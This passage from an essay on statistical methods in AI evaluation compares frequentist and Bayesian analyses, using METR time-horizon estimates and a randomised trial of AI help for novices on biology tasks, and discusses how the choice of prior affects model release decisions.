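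Evaluators have applied related models to other problems. NIST's mixed models also share information between tasks, and the AI Security Institute has proposed Bayesian models that assess an automated grader and the systems it grades at the same time. But careful analysts can build different models for the same purpose and get very different results. The Bayesian analysis of METR's tasks put the 80% time horizons of recent AI models at roughly a tenth of METR's figures. A statistician who works with METR replied that another Bayesian model had put them at about twice METR's figures. The statistician suspected that much of the disagreement came from tasks whose human completion times were guesses, because one model treated those guesses like measured times and the other handled them separately.

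### A trial analysed both ways

A randomised trial shows how differently the two approaches can describe a small number of successes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped people with little laboratory experience carry out biology tasks. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. They registered the main comparison in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know each participant's group.

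The main outcome was completing a sequence of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. The one-sided p-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur 76% of the time.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people succeeded. That left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so it could not have shown that AI did not help.

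The likelihood shows that the result is only weak evidence. Given that nine people succeeded in total, a split of four to five is about 2.4 times as probable if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds of success. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should still give the doubling a probability of about 30%.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks in the trial. For the same three-task sequence, they estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI helped at all. The raw ratio was 0.79, so information from the individual tasks moved the estimate from slight harm to modest benefit.

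The Bayesian analysis gives a narrower range of plausible effects, but it is weaker as confirmatory evidence. The researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related. The frequentist interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, does not rely on that assumption and is wider. Both intervals include no effect and a doubling of the success rate. Neither is much of a guide to the effects of late-2026 models. A prior for those models based on this trial would have to allow for more than a year of progress.

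### Whose prior should count?

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs probabilities. As the earlier example with 100 tasks showed, the best alarm threshold depends on how common dangerous models are and on the cost of each kind of mistake. A frequentist limit provides neither. After 300 trials without the behaviour, a Bayesian would expect it to occur about 3,300 times in a million uses with the uniform prior, 1,700 with Jeffreys' prior and 770 with Beta(1, 999). A company could use any of these estimates to weigh expected harm against the benefits of release, but a limit of "below 1% at 95% confidence" doesn't provide an expected harm.

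A regulator has good reason to distrust such estimates when they come from the developer, who wants to release the model, because choosing a favourable prior takes much less work than running 998 more trials. A rival company would have the same objection to a comparison based on its competitor's beliefs. Frequentist results also depend on choices, such as when to stop testing and which tasks to count as independent, but they do not require the reader to share the author's prior opinion of the model.

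Cousins wants experimenters to publish results that readers can combine with their own beliefs. In particle physics, a p-value and a confidence interval usually allow at least a rough Bayesian calculation, because the interval gives the measurement uncertainty σ and the reader can supply the prior width τ. He doubts that a Bayes factor with an arbitrary default τ would communicate a result better. If physicists publish Bayesian tests, he considers it essential that they show how the answer changes with the prior.

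Evaluators can publish the likelihood more easily than physicists when the data are simple. For 300 trials without a failure, it is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, where p is the probability of failure per trial, and anyone can multiply it by their own prior. For a hierarchical model, evaluators can publish the result of every attempt, with its task and task family, so that others can refit the model. Readers without the time or skill to do that need the results for several priors, including one that a sceptic would accept. The evaluator should choose these priors before the test, or a regulator could specify them.

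Suppose the regulator requires a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.5%. After 300 clean trials, the model meets that standard with Beta(1, 999) but not with the other two priors, so approval would depend entirely on whether the previous model's record applies to the new one. After about 600 clean trials, it would meet the standard with all three. Running 300 more trials is easier than settling whether the old record applies if each trial costs a few dollars, but at several hundred dollars each, the developer may prefer to defend the prior. The regulator can then ask for evidence that the two models are alike.
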